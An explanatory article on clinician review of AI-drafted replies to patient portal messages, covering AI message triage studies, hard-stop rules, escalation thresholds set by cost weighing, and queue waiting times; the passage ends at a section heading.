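# Clinician Review of AI-Drafted Health Advice and How Escalation Thresholds Are Set

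## What a clinician review queue is and how AI drafts came into it

A clinician review queue is the list of AI drafts or AI decisions waiting for a clinician to approve, edit or reject them. The most common kind is in the message inbox of a hospital or clinic. A patient sends a question, an AI system writes a reply (the draft), and a doctor, nurse or pharmacist (the reviewer) checks it before it goes out. American health systems began working this way in 2023, and by 2025 about two in five US hospitals reported using AI to write messages to patients. In 2026 a few health systems let a chatbot answer patients directly, with clinicians reading some of the conversations afterwards.

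Health systems defend both practices by arguing that a clinician will catch the AI mistakes that matter. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what the clinician sees and when.

### One message, from phone to reply

A patient portal is a secure website or app where patients can see their test results and visit notes and write to their care team. Some messages are simple, such as refill requests, but *Characterizing Patient-Clinician Communication in Secure Medical Messages* lists new symptoms, medication concerns and follow-up of existing disease among the usual topics.

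An invented patient, a 58-year-old woman, started the blood-pressure drug lisinopril last week. She sends a message saying that she feels dizzy when she stands up and asking whether she can take the tablet at night instead. At the end she adds that her left calf has been sore since a long flight on Sunday. The dizziness is routine, but soreness in one leg after a long flight can mean a blood clot, which needs a check the same day.

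At some health systems, AI helps patients write their messages before they send them. In April 2026, Vanderbilt Health began offering patients an assistant that asks a few follow-up questions and writes a fuller message, which the patient can edit or ignore. Either way, the patient's message goes to the clinic's inbox, which is often shared by a team (a "pool"). Snider (2026) reported that Emory Healthcare receives about 16,500 messages a day, roughly 8,000 of them requests for medical advice.

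*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first live trials, at Stanford in the summer of 2023. Stanford passed each eligible message to Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, classified the message as general, results, medications or paperwork. A stronger model, GPT-4, then received the instructions for that category, the patient's message, some items from the record such as age and allergies, and the note from the last clinic visit. The invented message would probably have gone under medications, since the patient asks about medication. If only an older visit note mentioned a previous clot, GPT-4 would not have received that information.

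The reviewer then opened the message and saw the draft with two buttons, one to start with the draft and one to start a blank reply. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, clinicians at NYU Langone Health could also ignore both buttons and use their ordinary reply window. Instead of replying, a reviewer can always do something else, such as phone the patient or pass the message to a doctor.

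Suppose the draft says that dizziness is common in the first weeks, that an evening dose is usually fine, and that rest and gentle stretching should help the calf. A nurse who reads the patient's whole message will delete the advice about the calf and pick up the phone, but one with forty more messages waiting may see a polite, correct answer to the question the patient asked and send it. Both nurses have reviewed the draft, and at Ochsner Health in Louisiana the same footer would appear under either reply. The American Medical Association's *Never terse, always on* reports that this footer tells patients their clinician edited and approved the text.

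Stanford did not generate drafts for messages in languages other than English, messages with attachments or messages that someone else sent on the patient's behalf. Of the 12,844 replies that clinicians sent during the trial, 75% had a draft available, 20% had none because of these exclusions, and 5% had none because of technical limits. Garcia and colleagues counted a draft as used when the clinician clicked the button to start with it, which happened about a fifth of the time, but these clicks don't measure how carefully clinicians read the text.

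### Why hospitals tried it

Portals spread after a 2009 federal law, the HITECH Act, paid American providers to adopt electronic records. By 2024, 92% of hospitals offered secure messaging, according to the federal office for health information technology (ASTP, 2025). Papers on AI drafting often cite a 157% rise in messages during the pandemic, and *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the higher rate persisted.

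AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports the best recent count, which a team at NYU Langone Health made using records from more than 2,000 hospitals on Epic's system. Messages per active patient rose 153%, from 0.99 a year in 2020 to 2.50 in 2025. Among patients who wrote at all, the rate rose from 2.2 to 5.4. Office visits also rose by 17% and phone calls fell by only 6%, so the messages added to existing work. Over the same years, NYU Langone Health reports, the number of people with an active Epic record grew from 94 million to 140 million. Together, these figures imply that patients sent roughly 93 million messages in 2020 and 350 million in 2025, though part of that increase comes from more people having an Epic record.

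Health systems tried other remedies, such as dedicated teams and software to sort messages. Medicare introduced billing codes for messages that involve a medical decision and take more than five minutes of a clinician's time over seven days. But few physicians used the codes, and message volume fell only modestly.

Having AI draft replies looked like a more direct answer. UC San Diego Health began in the spring of 2023, according to *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (2025), and Stanford followed in July. Ochsner started that autumn with about 100 clinicians and used AI only for what it called simple messages. Healthcare Brew's *Ochsner Health turns to AI to help clinicians reply to patient messages* (2023) describes these as routine questions that involved neither diagnosis nor clinical judgement. The invented patient's question about her tablets might have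 seemed like one of these.

Use of AI drafting has since widened. BJC HealthCare and WashU Medicine in St. Louis, which receive more than 5 million portal messages a year, have extended Epic's drafting tool to all their outpatient providers, according to WashU IT. At Memorial Hermann in Houston, the tool also drafts the notes that explain test results to patients, and Epic says it has helped staff there write over 55,000 messages.

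### What researchers have studied

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 366 American studies published between 2009 and September 2025. A scoping review describes the research in a field without pooling results into one estimate. Only 35 of the studies concern AI-drafted replies, all published in 2023 or later, and most of those 35 used simulated or de-identified messages. Typically, clinicians or members of the public compare AI replies with human ones for accuracy, clarity and empathy, and they often rate the AI replies at least as highly.

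Those ratings are useful, but they are limited evidence about a review queue, because a rater in such a study has only a short stack of messages to judge and no other work. The live pilots are closer to ordinary work. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians in those pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Heavy editing could reflect careful reviewers or poor drafts, and the usual measures, message length and the number of characters changed, don't distinguish correcting a dose from making a greeting friendlier.

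The review also left out research letters, brief reports and industry case studies, where results from a new tool often appear first. A team with some of the same members had included research letters in its earlier review of 23 drafting studies. Hu and colleagues classified at least six of those studies as taking place in a live record system. In one of the six, physicians rated drafts that the software had produced in the background.

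### Four places to put the clinician

"Clinician oversight" covers at least four arrangements, and they protect patients in different ways.

The invented nurse worked under the arrangement that most hospitals use, in which the AI writes a draft for a clinician to edit. Nothing goes out until a person sends it, so a reviewer who notices a wrong dose can correct it before it reaches the patient. But reviewers can miss errors, and two well-known biases make that more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a nurse might approve a draft that recommends ibuprofen without opening the chart, which lists kidney disease. Anchoring is the tendency to let a first suggestion influence later judgement. A doctor who would have thought of a clot might read "muscle strain" in the draft and ask about exercise instead. Anchoring may affect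 even a clinician who rejects the draft and starts a blank reply, because they have usually read the draft by then. Checking drafts before they are sent also doesn't help a patient whose urgent message sits unopened overnight.

In other cases, the AI reaches a decision and a clinician has to sign it. Prescription renewal is the obvious example, and Utah's pilots of AI renewals began this way. The clinician can stop a bad decision completely by refusing to sign. But the clinician can only approve or reject the decision, and making an informed approval means going back to the record and redoing part of the work. If the AI never asked the patient about a new symptom, the record won't contain the answer that would have changed the decision.

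Neither arrangement suits a chatbot, because a patient in a live conversation expects an answer in seconds. A health system can instead have a clinician supervise the conversation live and step in when needed. The clinician can correct bad advice before the patient acts on it, but the patient will usually have read it already. One clinician can also follow only a limited number of conversations at once.

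The loosest arrangement is to release everything and review a sample later. This is too late to help a patient who has already been harmed, but it protects later patients if reviewers recognise the fault and someone fixes it. Rare faults can take a long time to find. If a service has 1,000 conversations a day, clinicians read 20 of them at random, and a dangerous error occurs once in every 1,000, reviewers would see the error about once every 50 days. By then, about 50 patients would have received it.

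### Measuring a check

A few terms from medical testing describe how well these checks work. For example, a filter might read 1,000 patient messages, 20 of which describe something urgent, such as chest pain or signs of a stroke.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly urgent or faulty items that a check flags. If the filter flags 18 of the 20 urgent messages, its sensitivity is 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless items that a check leaves unflagged. If the filter passes over 931 of the 980 harmless messages, such as refill requests, its specificity is 95%.
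- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged items that really are urgent or faulty. The filter has flagged 18 urgent messages and 49 harmless ones, so the value is 18 out of 67, or 27%.
- **Under-triage** means treating an urgent case as less urgent than it is, as when a clinic books a patient with crushing chest pain for next week.
- **Over-triage** means treating a case as more urgent than it is, as when a clinic sends a patient with a mild cold to the emergency room.

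Urgent messages are so rare that nearly three in four alarms from a filter with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity are false. Even a small error rate among the harmless messages produces more alarms than the urgent messages do.

The same terms apply to the human reviewer. A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of faulty drafts they stop or correct. A nurse who adjusts the wording of every draft may still have a sensitivity of zero.

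### How far it had spread by 2026

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) provides the most reliable national figure. Of 2,203 hospitals that answered a survey between April and October 2025, 42% (weighted to represent the country) used AI to generate portal messages. Of those, 77% relied only on the vendor of their record system, so the vendor largely determines what a reviewer sees. The survey's only questions about portal messages were whether the hospital used AI to generate them and whether the tool came from its record vendor or another source. The results therefore don't show whether anyone checks the messages, and they count a pilot in one clinic the same as a full rollout.

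A smaller poll, of executives at 120 health systems, found 36% using AI to draft replies to patients in 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports growth of 80% in a year, which implies about 20% in 2025. Given that growth, the 42% is probably out of date. The two surveys are more consistent than they seem, since one counts hospitals and the other counts systems, and a large system may own dozens of hospitals.

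Health systems still appear to require staff to review AI-drafted inbox messages before sending them. BJC and WashU state that the AI never sends messages directly to patients, and Ochsner requires a member of the care team to review each one. No health system appears to have announced dropping this step.

About 32% of American adults now ask AI chatbots about their health, according to a poll cited in the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026), and some health systems want patients to have those conversations with the systems' own chatbots. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut launched PatientGPT in April 2026 with K Health, a company it partly owns. The chatbot draws on the patient's own record, explains lab results and, when a patient describes symptoms, asks questions and recommends a level of care. Atlantic Health in New Jersey has since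 begun a gradual launch of its own version. Two other systems, Sutter Health and Reid Health, had started small trials of Emmie, Epic's chatbot, by April.

AI answers now reach patients before any clinician has seen them. In a statement circulated by the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026), Hartford said PatientGPT does not "diagnose, prescribe treatment, or operate autonomously" and passes patients to clinicians when doubt or risk persists. These limits on the chatbot's role do not mean that a clinician checks each answer first. Palmer (2026) reports in *Hospitals roll out chatbots* that a provider monitored every conversation during the pilot, but does not say whether the provider could intervene. After launch, providers were to read about 20 random conversations a day, while a second AI agent reviewed every conversation.

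K Health's founder said there were no apparent safety issues in the pilot's 400 conversations. Earlier, testers trying to provoke failures had found some, including under-triage of urgent symptoms, in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios. Adam Rodman, an internist who studies clinical reasoning, told Palmer that this rate is not abnormal for this kind of test but is hard to interpret without knowing which scenarios the testers used. Laurah Turner of the University of Cincinnati asked how Hartford would find out if the chatbot under-triaged a patient and the reviewing agent didn't flag it.

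By August, Hartford was on track to invite more than 1 million adults to use PatientGPT by the end of the year (HealthTech, 2026). At 20 conversations a day, its clinicians would read about 7,300 a year, regardless of how many patients accept the invitation.

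## Sorting incoming messages: which go straight to a clinician

When clinic staff read portal messages in the order they arrive, an urgent one can wait behind dozens of refill requests. Providence, a health system in the western US, built a tool to sort its messages. Its account of the tool, *Provaria* (2025), gives the example of a patient who wrote about worsening depression. Staff reading the inbox in order might have taken three days to reach the message.

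Clinics can sort messages in three steps. They start with hard stops, fixed rules that send a message to a clinician whatever its estimated risk. They then sort what is left by type, so that refill requests go to one team and new symptoms to another. Last, a model estimates how urgent each message is, and the clinic escalates those above a cut-off.

### Hard stops

Legion Health uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must pass a patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects suicidality, severe adverse effects, pregnancy or signs of mania, or if the patient asks for a human review. Utah also bars the AI from starting a new drug, changing a dose, or renewing controlled substances, benzodiazepines (sedatives such as diazepam) or antipsychotics.

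Software can enforce the ban on antipsychotics by looking up the drug's name. Mania is much harder to detect, because patients rarely name it. One might write that they have slept three hours a night all week and have never felt better. Other patients might hint at pregnancy by mentioning a late period, or at suicide by writing that they won't need refills after this one. The woman with the sore calf would get past a list that included chest pain, stroke and blood clots, since she mentions none of them.

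In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and judged that 165 described a hazard. Hand-written keyword and pattern rules flagged 10 of the 165, along with 32 harmless messages. These were not Legion's rules, and a language model looking for the same dangers would probably recognise more paraphrases. The patients' wording helps to explain the result, since about 59% of their messages contained colloquial expressions, compared with 20% of scenarios that physicians had written for testing. People have the same difficulty. *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description* links missed urgency on a Danish out-of-hours phone line to callers who described their symptoms in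 unusual ways.

A service can avoid some of this by asking patients about their symptoms. NHS 111 online, England's symptom checker, lists emergency symptoms on its opening page, so the patient only has to recognise one. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* ran ten invented cases through it in September 2025. The opening page sent three straight to the emergency number, for chest pain, signs of a stroke and sudden confusion, while the others needed between 8 and 22 questions. A clinic's software can't screen a portal message this way, because the patient has already written it by the time the software receives it.

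The software may not respond even when a patient states the danger plainly. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026, can show a crisis-line banner when someone describes suicidal thoughts. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote a scenario in which a 27-year-old reports such thoughts and names a method. The banner appeared in all 16 versions that contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 that also included normal blood test results. In further scenarios, it appeared in only 4 of 14, and more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for those who had one. A clinic could test its own hard stops the same way, by adding irrelevant details to a message that should trigger one and checking that it still does.

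### Sorting by type of request

Messages that trigger no hard stop can still go to different people. At Kaiser Permanente Northern California, software labels messages by topic before they reach a doctor's inbox, and a regional team of medical assistants, phone staff, pharmacists and doctors handles many of them. *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* explains that nurses with triage experience labelled more than 20,000 messages to train the software, which went into the record system in May 2022. According to the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research, the software labelled about three-quarters of nearly 5 million messages over five months of 2023, and regional staff resolved 1.5 million without involving the patient's own doctor. Some labels mark messages that should reach a doctor faster.

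This kind of sorting mainly saves doctors' time, but it also affects safety because the label determines who reads the message and what they expect to find. A pharmacist reviewing medication questions looks for doses and interactions, and could miss a sore calf mentioned at the end of a message about lisinopril.

Clinicians don't always agree on a message's type. In *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues asked five neurologists to sort 503 real messages to an epilepsy clinic into four types: prescriptions, test results, referrals, and medical questions or multiple topics. All five chose the same type for only 66% of the messages. The best of six language models matched the majority's choice 86% of the time, and the worst 69%. Grouping messages on multiple topics with medical questions is a sensible precaution,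 because a symptom mentioned at the end of a refill request should then still reach someone who is looking for symptoms.

In English general practice, patients often sort their own messages. Patients using Patchs, an online consultation system, choose between a clinical and an administrative request, then answer fixed questions in their own words. *Patient experiences of an online consultation system* notes that staff aim to reply within a time the practice sets, such as 48 working hours. A patient who picks the wrong kind of request may wait some time before anyone notices the mistake.

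### Models that estimate urgency

To evaluate a model that predicts urgency, researchers need clinicians to judge which messages are urgent. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, found no accepted standard for these judgments outside emergency medicine and noted that they vary with a clinician's specialty, experience and location.

The models' results in the epilepsy study depend heavily on how many neurologists must agree that a message is urgent. Based on the percentages that Moura Junior and colleagues report, all five neurologists called about 13 messages urgent, and at least three of the five called about 60 urgent. Five of the six models missed none of the 13. When the standard was the larger group of 60, GPT-5 missed one and raised about 95 false alarms, GPT-4o missed 7 with about 59 false alarms, and GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model that a hospital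 can run on its own computers, missed 26. The perfect scores therefore come from the clearest cases, and because there were only about 13 of these, the true sensitivity could be as low as 75%.

Earlier results looked reassuring partly because researchers wrote the messages. For *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* (Pham, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2024), two kidney specialists invented 150 messages, 50 of them emergencies. GPT-4 sorted 93% of the messages correctly, and missed four emergencies in one run and one in another. *Detecting Emergencies in Patient Portal Messages Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 98% on messages to Vanderbilt, for the narrower task of spotting emergencies.

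Basu and colleagues ran the hardest test so far, using 2,000 messages from 1,679 patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio between 2023 and 2025, after removing purely administrative ones. Three physicians labelled each message without seeing any AI output or each other's answers, and a majority vote settled most disagreements. The researchers told the language models to put safety first and escalate when in doubt, but GPT-5.5 flagged only 53 of the 165 hazards, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 49, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 3.

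GPT-5.5 flagged 85% of the hazards in 41 scenarios written by physicians, but 32% of those in real messages. When given similar labelled messages as examples, it flagged 100% of the hazards in the scenarios and 26% in the real messages. A clinic that tested this set-up only on invented messages would have concluded that it was ready to use.

The researchers also adjusted simpler tools until they missed few hazards. Among those that caught at least 85% of hazards, the best was a statistical model based on word frequencies. Per 1,000 messages, it raised 729 alerts and missed 12 hazards. It caught 85.5% of hazards, which isn't much better than the 73% or so that would be caught by flagging the same number of messages at random. Another method sent a message to a clinician if at least two of 13 tools flagged it. It missed 5 hazards per 1,000 messages but raised 878 alerts, so clinicians would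 still have to read most messages.

Language models may have done so much better in the epilepsy clinic because the dangers there were less varied. An urgent message to an epilepsy clinic usually concerns seizures or drug reactions, while the Medicaid hazards included substance use, pregnancy problems and children's overdoses. Missing context can't explain the difference, because in both studies the models received a single message without the patient's history. The Medicaid patients were also unusually ill, with about four emergency department visits a year each, roughly four times the average for adults on Medicaid. Still, the three physicians labelled the messages from the text alone and agreed closely before the vote, which suggests that the messages contained enough information for a doctor to recognise most of the hazards.

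Gatto and colleagues rank messages instead of sorting them into urgency categories. Their model compares two messages at a time and picks the one a clinician should see first. It compares every pair, which takes 435 comparisons for an inbox of 30, and the messages with the most wins go to the top. Training small models for this task raised their sorting scores by about 15 points. For most of the data, though, an AI system inferred each message's urgency from the clinician's reply, so if the clinician missed the danger, the urgency label is wrong too. A ranking also doesn't establish how far down the list someone at the clinic has to read before going home.

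*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) suggests that escalating cases when the model reports being unsure would do little to improve safety. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 96% of their answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

### Advice to a patient: the ChatGPT Health test

The best-known test of AI triage in 2026 concerned ChatGPT Health's advice to patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 scenarios and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. Three physicians had set the correct answers using clinical guidelines.

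ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. It also overestimated the urgency of 65% of the cases that needed only care at home, mostly by recommending a routine appointment. Reassurance from a relative made little difference in clear cases, but in borderline cases it raised the share of changed answers from 3% to 13%.

The 52% comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. Of the 33 errors, 28 involved asthma. In a separate check using stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the main artery, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage in any of 128 responses. It seems to have had trouble with emergencies that were still developing, when the patient could still speak in full sentences or keep fluids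 down.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the answer format also affected the result, because the chatbot had to pick a letter from A to D and could not ask questions. They gave the same scenarios to six other models, but not to ChatGPT Health. On the four emergency scenarios, the models under-triaged 17% of the time when they picked a letter and 50% when they answered freely. Every free-text error was a recommendation for same-day care that counted as "within 24 to 48 hours", and 60% of the free-text answers included advice to seek emergency care if some further sign was present. The effect was reversed in an experiment with their own asthma scenario, where three models chose the emergency department at most 24% of the time when picking a letter and every time in free text.

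Their objection applies less to a clinic's inbox, where software has to put each message in a category and usually can't ask the patient anything. But mistakes do less harm in an inbox than in a chatbot's advice to patients. If sorting software wrongly marks a message as routine, a nurse should still read it later that day or week, whereas a patient whom a chatbot tells to wait may not contact anyone. A false alarm in the inbox takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, but a patient who follows over-cautious advice may spend a night in an emergency department and pay for it.

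Under-triage occurs in more than one product. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

### How telephone triage compares

People also miss urgent cases when they triage by telephone. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, a panel of 24 physicians listened to 1,294 recorded calls to Danish out-of-hours services. They found clinically relevant under-triage in 3.7% of the calls that nurses took with computer support and 7.3% of those that general practitioners took. The nurses also over-triaged 9.1% of their calls.

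A high overall safety rate for triage can hide a much lower rate among the patients at most risk. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a systematic review that rated telephone triage as safe for 97% of all patients, 89% of those with high urgency and 46% of those in high-risk groups. Online symptom checkers show a similar gap. *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* compared the Finnish checker Omaolo with nurses in 877 real cases. Omaolo's assessments were counted as safe in 97.6% of cases, but its sensitivity for urgent cases was only 62.6%.

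NHS 111's telephone line allows a closer comparison with software. A call handler without clinical training works through scripted questions, and for about half of callers a clinician, usually a nurse, then rings back and triages them again. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) followed 98,946 calls that went through both steps and checked who went into hospital within 24 hours.

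For the NHS 111 calls in the table, "urgent" means that the caller had a hospital stay, and a flag means that the call handler or clinician judged that the caller needed care within two hours. For the messages, physicians decided what was urgent. The NHS 111 percentages are calculated from the counts that Sexton and colleagues report.

| What did the sorting | Urgent cases missed | Other cases flagged |
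|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, epilepsy clinic messages (Moura Junior and colleagues) | 2% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5, Medicaid messages (Basu and colleagues) | 68% | 14% |
| Word-frequency model, Medicaid messages (Basu and colleagues) | 15% | 72% |
| Call handlers, NHS 111 (Sexton and colleagues) | 18% | 70% |
| Clinicians, same NHS 111 calls (Sexton and colleagues) | 55% | 18% |

The call handlers and the word-frequency model both flag most cases and still miss about one urgent case in six. NHS 111 can use a cautious first step because a clinician rings back, and Basu and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for messages.

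The clinicians' 55% looks worse than it is, since many patients who end up in hospital can safely wait more than two hours. If a flag means care within six hours, clinicians missed 19% and call handlers 6%. A hospital stay is also a rough measure of urgency, because most of the patients clinicians judged less urgent went home within a day. Still, the odds of potential under-triage varied about 16-fold across the middle 95% of clinicians. They were also higher for calls between midnight and 6am and for calls shorter than five minutes.

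Nurses on the phone can ask follow-up questions, such as whether a calf is swollen, but none of the message-sorting models in these studies could. A fairer comparison would have triage nurses and software sort the same written messages, with other clinicians setting the reference answers.

### What clinics escalate in practice

Health systems describe the messages they escalate more readily than they report how many there are. The Southern California Permanente Medical Group gives shortness of breath as an example, and Permanente's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top* adds chest pain. Providence mentions worsening depression. Together with Legion's list and the opening page of NHS 111 online, these examples show broad agreement on obvious emergencies but give less guidance on less clear cases, such as a sore calf or three nights without sleep.

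The results that health systems publish mostly concern speed. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* describes the Southern California tool, which sorted more than 3 million messages in its first two years. The average reply time for high-acuity messages fell from 22 hours to 5, but the group also opened a central hub of clinicians to answer messages, so the software may not account for the whole drop. At NYU Langone Health, the median time before someone read an urgent message sent outside office hours fell from 66 minutes to 22, according to *Developing artificial intelligence to help prioritise patient portal messages*. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, reports that replies there now take about one day instead of three. These figures leave out urgent messages the software did not flag, which could wait longer than before if staff always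 start with the flagged ones.

TechTarget also reports that the Southern California tool was 81% accurate, compared with 44% for the urgency patients chose themselves. Accuracy is a poor guide to safety when urgent messages are rare. If 20 messages in 1,000 are urgent, a tool that flags nothing is 98% accurate. The group says it deliberately let the tool wrongly flag more messages as urgent, which lowers accuracy but should catch more of the urgent ones.

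NHS 111 publishes how its cases are divided. Its call handlers send about 24% of callers directly to emergency care, pass about 50% to an urgent care provider and advise 15% to look after themselves. The American message-sorting tools described here do not appear to have published figures for the share of messages they escalate or the share of urgent messages they miss, and Legion's published terms don't include an escalation rate either. Southern California could estimate how many urgent messages its tool misses by having clinicians label a random sample of the messages left in the ordinary queue.

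## Setting the escalation threshold

A model scores each message for urgency, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before a nurse stops other work to read the message. That cut-off is the escalation threshold. Hard stops bypass it, and obvious emergencies score above almost any threshold. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that talk to patients, found that even weak agents reliably escalated clear emergencies. The threshold matters more for messages like the one about the sore calf, where danger is possible but unlikely.

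### The cost rule

A clinic can work out a threshold by comparing what a prompt look costs with the harm it is likely to prevent. Let p be the chance that a message is urgent, C_m the harm of leaving an urgent message in the ordinary queue, C_r the cost of a prompt look, and s the chance that the reviewer who looks recognises the urgency. The clinic pays C_r every time it escalates. It avoids C_m only when the message is urgent and the reviewer notices, which has a probability of s × p. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when s × p × C_m is greater than C_r, or:

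p > C_r / (s × C_m)

The simplest way to weigh leaving an urgent message against reviewing a message unnecessarily is to count how many unnecessary reviews would be equally bad. Suppose a clinic judges that leaving an urgent message is as bad as 500 unnecessary prompt reviews. If the reviewer always recognises urgency, the threshold is a 1 in 500 (0.2%) chance that the message is urgent. If the reviewer recognises urgency only half the time, the threshold rises to 0.4%. A message with a 0.3% risk is worth showing to the first reviewer but not to the second.

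It makes sense to send fewer messages to a weaker reviewer, because each review takes as much time as a stronger reviewer's but prevents less harm.

C_m covers only the harm from waiting, because staff will eventually read the message. The threshold can be fairly high if they clear the ordinary queue within an hour, since waiting then does little harm, but it should be much lower if they take three days. C_r includes the reviewer's time, the delay to other patients, and any needless phone calls or hospital visits that follow.

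Doctors use the same reasoning to decide on treatment. *The threshold model revisited* explains the version Pauker and Kassirer introduced, in which a doctor treats when the probability of disease is above the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value. The penalties for errors vary from place to place. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a triage test for Nigerian primary care, assigns a penalty of 50 to a missed emergency in a scenario where hospitals have spare capacity, and a penalty of 8 to an unnecessary urgent referral in a scenario where they are nearly full.

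### A day of 1,000 messages

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages a day, 20 of them urgent. At one cut-off, its model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it flags 116 messages a day, 98 of them non-urgent, and misses 2 urgent ones. At a lower cut-off, sensitivity rises to 98% and specificity falls to 70%, so the model flags about 314 messages a day and misses, on average, two urgent ones every five days.

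The table compares these cut-offs with flagging nothing and flagging everything, assuming each review takes three minutes. The last column also assumes that reviewers recognise every urgent message they see.

| Setting | Messages flagged | Urgent ones missed | Hours of prompt looks | Best choice if one miss is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 20 | 0 | fewer than 6 looks |
| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 116 | 2 | 5.8 | 6 to 124 looks |
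| 98% sensitivity, 70% specificity | 314 | 0.4 | 15.7 | 124 to 1,716 looks |
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | more than 1,716 looks |

Moving to the lower cut-off adds 198 looks a day and finds 1.6 more urgent messages, or one for every 124 looks, which take about six hours. The added messages have an average risk of about 0.8%. A clinic that counts a miss as equal to 500 looks should review messages with a risk above 0.2%, or above 0.4% if its reviewers recognise only half of the urgent messages, so it should accept the extra work in either case. The 686 messages that remain unflagged have an average risk of 0.06%, which is too low to justify a prompt look.

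Developers often choose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which maximises the Youden index. Here that is the first cut-off, with a sum of 180 against 168. But the index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one of specificity. Since this clinic has 49 harmless messages for every urgent one, the index in effect counts a miss as 49 false alarms. A clinic that had decided a miss was as bad as 500 false alarms would end up with the wrong cut-off.

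How well reviewers recognise urgent messages can matter more than the threshold. If they recognise half of the urgent messages they see, they act on 9 of the 20 at the first cut-off and 9.8 at the second, lower one. If they recognise 60% at the first cut-off, they act on 10.8 without having to review more messages. The lower cut-off could also make recognition worse, because reviewers would see 15 harmless messages for each urgent one instead of about five.

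### Waiting times and the urgent lane

Escalation helps only if someone reads the message soon. In the simplest queue model, messages arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in order, with review times that vary. The average wait is the average review time multiplied by the ratio of the reviewer's busy time to idle time.

A reviewer who can clear 20 messages an hour spends three minutes on each. If 16 arrive an hour, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and the average wait is 3 × 80 ÷ 20, or 12 minutes. If 19 arrive, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, and the average wait is 57 minutes. Three more messages an hour make the wait almost five times as long because the reviewer has little idle time to catch up after a busy spell.

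In a single queue, a patient with signs of a stroke waits an average of 57 minutes, like everyone else. The reviewer could instead finish the current message and then take flagged messages first. If the 19 messages an hour have the same mix as the 1,000-message day, the standard formula for a queue with two priority levels gives flagged messages an average wait of about 3 minutes at the first cut-off and 4 minutes at the second. The other messages wait an average of 64 and 81 minutes, respectively. The average over all messages is still 57 minutes, because taking flagged messages first changes the order of the work without adding staff time.

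Urgent messages that the model misses wait in the slow lane. With those included, urgent messages wait an average of about 9 minutes at the first cut-off and 6 at the second. The cut-off can also be too low, because if the model flags everything, every message goes into the urgent lane and the wait returns to 57 minutes.

In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the same pattern when they simulated a radiologist reading brain scans. The simulated AI tool moved scans to the front of the queue when it suspected a blocked large artery. With the radiologist busy 80% of the time, patients with a blockage saved the most time when the tool wrongly flagged about 20% of other scans. Above that rate, they saved less time, while the delay for patients with one type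 of brain bleed grew to about 50 minutes.

Mastrianni and colleagues then simulated two tools, one for blocked arteries and one for that type of bleed. Patients with a different bleed, which neither tool looked for, waited longer than they would have without AI. A message filter that looks for chest pain and suicidal thoughts could delay the woman with the sore calf in the same way.

*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), an earlier FDA model, found that triage tools help most in busy, short-staffed departments. The same is true of the message queue. At 16 messages an hour, the average wait is 12 minutes, so the urgent lane can save at most 12 minutes on average.

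### Whether a 1% risk really means 1%

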